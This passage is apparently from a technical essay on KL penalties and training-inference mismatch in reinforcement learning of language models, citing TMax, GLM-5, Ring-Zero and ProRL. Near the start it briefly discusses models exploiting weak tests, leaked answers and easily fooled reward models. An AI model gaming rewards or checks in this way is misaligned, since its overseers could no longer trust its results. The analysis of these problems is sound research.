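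The distinction between a check and a learned reward is also not always clear. The GLM-5 team used judge models for some of the pass-or-fail rewards in its reasoning stage, and a judge model can miss certain kinds of mistakes, like any other reward model.

A KL penalty would be an indirect remedy for weak tests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it stopped drift earlier but did not improve quality at a given amount of drift. A cheat that takes only a few unusual tokens also adds very little KL. Ivison and colleagues instead had GPT-5.6 Sol repair the tests or remove leaked answers in 12,440 tasks, and they dropped 1,036 others.

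### The trade-off in TMax

In the TMax project, Ivison and colleagues found that many runs collapsed after about 300 steps. Runs with a small KL penalty collapsed less severely but had lower reward overall than runs without it, so the team set the penalty's coefficient to zero.

That decision fits how the team chose a model. Most runs lasted 500 steps, and the team tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that scored best on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks. If a run collapses at step 350, the checkpoint from step 300 is unaffected. A penalty that lowers the reward throughout would probably make that checkpoint worse, and the stability it adds would come too late to help. The penalty could be worthwhile for a team that wants to train for thousands of steps, and Ivison and colleagues think that longer, more stable runs would give much better models.

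The result is useful, but the paper describes it in only one sentence, with no coefficient or curve. The drop it reports is in training reward, and a run with slightly lower training reward could still do as well on new tasks, particularly when so many of the training tests are incomplete.

### Why long agent runs shift attention to the sampling policy

An agent works through a task in many turns, using tools and reading their output. TMax allowed up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens per attempt. Instability grew after about 10 turns, and it didn't appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5 turns. Over attempts this long, small differences between the policy and the sampling policy can add up. If the two diverge by 0.0001 nats per token, the total divergence over 60,000 generated tokens is 6 nats.

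One source of these differences is the mismatch between the program that generates text and the one that computes gradients. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ratios that are easy to mix up:

mismatch ratio = probability in the training program before the update / probability in the generating program

update ratio = probability in the training program now / probability in the training program before the update

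Suppose the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.050, and the training program gives it 0.060 with the same parameters. After some updates, the training program gives it 0.066. The mismatch ratio is 1.2, the update ratio is 1.1, and the token is now 1.32 times as likely as it was under the generating program. A standard clip at 0.2 doesn't remove this token's gradient, because it acts on the update ratio, which is still between 0.8 and 1.2.

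The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. Weighting tokens by the mismatch ratio only partly helps. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that the weight corrects the probability of the next token given the text so far, but not how often the model would have written that text.

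The GLM-5 team limits these differences directly. In the reasoning stage, it ignores a token if its mismatch ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. In the agent stage, generation continues while the policy changes, so one attempt can contain text from several versions of the policy. The team records each token's probability at generation rather than storing all those versions. It then divides the token's current probability by the recorded one and ignores the token if this ratio falls outside a set range.

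This rule is stricter than PPO's clip. PPO still raises a good token's probability when its ratio has fallen to 0.7, but GLM-5's rule, with the same range of 0.2, would ignore it. The team also discards an entire attempt if the oldest policy version used to generate it is too many versions behind the current one.

A KL penalty toward the reference can help indirectly, though it doesn't measure any of this, since the reference never generated the text. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, reports that removing the KL penalty caused a catastrophic failure in which the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities grew without limit. With the penalty, all the training measures stayed stable. A plausible explanation is that the penalty kept tokens from becoming extremely unlikely, and the two programs disagree most on such tokens.

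The Ring-Zero team also stabilized training more directly, by changing the probability ratio so that its numerator came from the training program. The penalty might therefore matter less in a system that computes its ratios well. TMax's result agrees with Ring-Zero's on stability, as do Shah and colleagues' experiments with stale data, where training was unstable without a penalty. The disagreement is over whether the stability is worth the lost reward, which probably depends on how badly a run fails without the penalty.

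### Moving the reference instead of removing the penalty

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's running averages. Replacing the reference returns the measured drift to zero, so the policy can drift further from where it started.

The NVIDIA team says that arguments for removing the penalty apply mostly to base models, which haven't had supervised fine-tuning. Its run started from a model that could already write coherent chains of reasoning, so staying near the reference was more valuable. The distinction is sensible, but Ring-Zero seems to be a counterexample, because the "zero RL" in its title normally means reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model.

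The team compared plain GRPO with three ways of keeping the policy's choices varied: a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a higher upper clip limit, and a bonus for randomness that switched on when variety fell too low. All three helped somewhat. The bonus needed careful tuning, so the team combined the higher clip limit with the KL penalty in the final recipe.

Training then consisted of eight runs. Towards the end of the first, validation scores became unstable, and continuing that run led to a sharp drop on programming problems. The team reset the reference and the optimiser and resumed with the same settings, and the scores kept improving. Later runs added new data, penalised answers that never ended, doubled the number of responses per prompt to 32, and lengthened the context. These changes make it hard to say how much the later resets contributed. The first reset is better evidence because the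 settings stayed the same, but it changed the optimiser's state as well as the reference.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains the benefit by saying that the accumulated KL from a fixed reference eventually dominates the objective and leaves little useful gradient. The survey's own formula makes this less obvious at such a small coefficient. For each token, the update multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by

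weighted advantage + β × (π_ref / π − 1)

At β = 0.0001, the second term is about −0.0001 for a token that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference, and only 0.1 for one that has become 1,000 times less likely. A typical advantage is around 1 or −1. The KL term can make up most of the loss's value, because the advantages in a group average zero, but still supply little of the gradient. Its effect might add up over many updates, since it always points back to the reference while the advantages of good and bad answers partly cancel. But clearing the optimiser may have caused much of the effect. A run that reset only the reference or only the optimiser would settle this.

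Resets do nearly the opposite of Ziegler and colleagues' controller, which raised β when drift passed its target. When drift jumps in a ProRL run, the team may reset the reference to the current policy. The penalty then limits drift within each stage, but total drift can keep growing, as it can with a penalty toward the sampling policy. If every stage reached its optimum and the rewards stayed fixed, n resets would give the same policy as a single run with coefficient β/(n + 1).

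### What happens with learned reward models

Recipes that use learned reward models generally keep the KL penalty. According to Lambert, most implementations of preference training still measured KL against a reference model in 2026. According to the survey, most of the papers it covers also include a KL term, though it covers many that use verifiable rewards.

Some of these recipes have further limits that a published coefficient doesn't reveal. InstructGPT's developers mixed pretraining text into the updates. For DPO, Lambert describes an extra term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred response likely:

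extra loss = −α × log π(w|x) / (length of w)

Here w is the preferred response and α sets the term's weight. Suppose the preferred response has 50 tokens, and its log-probability and that of the rejected response both fall by 10 nats. DPO's standard loss doesn't change, because the margin between the two responses is the same, but the extra loss rises by 0.2α. Two DPO runs with the same β can therefore drift differently if only one includes this term. Lambert also observes that many such additions disappear from a research group's next model, so they may solve problems specific to one set-up.

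*GLM-5* seems to be an exception to the usual pattern. After the reasoning and agent stages, a general stage uses learned reward models, and the description of that stage mentions no KL penalty. The team acknowledges that reward models that assign a single score are easy to exploit. It combines them with fixed rules and with language models that write out their evaluations, and it considers these evaluators harder to fool but noisier. It also uses answers written by human experts to counter the wordy, formulaic style that models tend to develop when they learn only from model-written text.

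The final stage then brings back something very close to a KL penalty. Training one skill after another had eroded earlier skills, so the team used checkpoints from the previous stages as teachers. The policy writes a response, and each token's advantage is

log [π_teacher(token | context) / π(token | context)]

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the policy gives it 0.3, the advantage is 0.69 and the update makes the token more likely. This is the penalty that PPO subtracts from its reward, with a teacher in place of the reference and no other reward. The GLM-5 team let the policy drift while it learned to reason, then pulled it back towards its earlier checkpoints. Lin and colleagues' model averaging also repaired forgetting after training. A published recipe can't show whether either approach preserves more skill than a small penalty throughout training, for the same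 final reasoning ability, without a second run for comparison.
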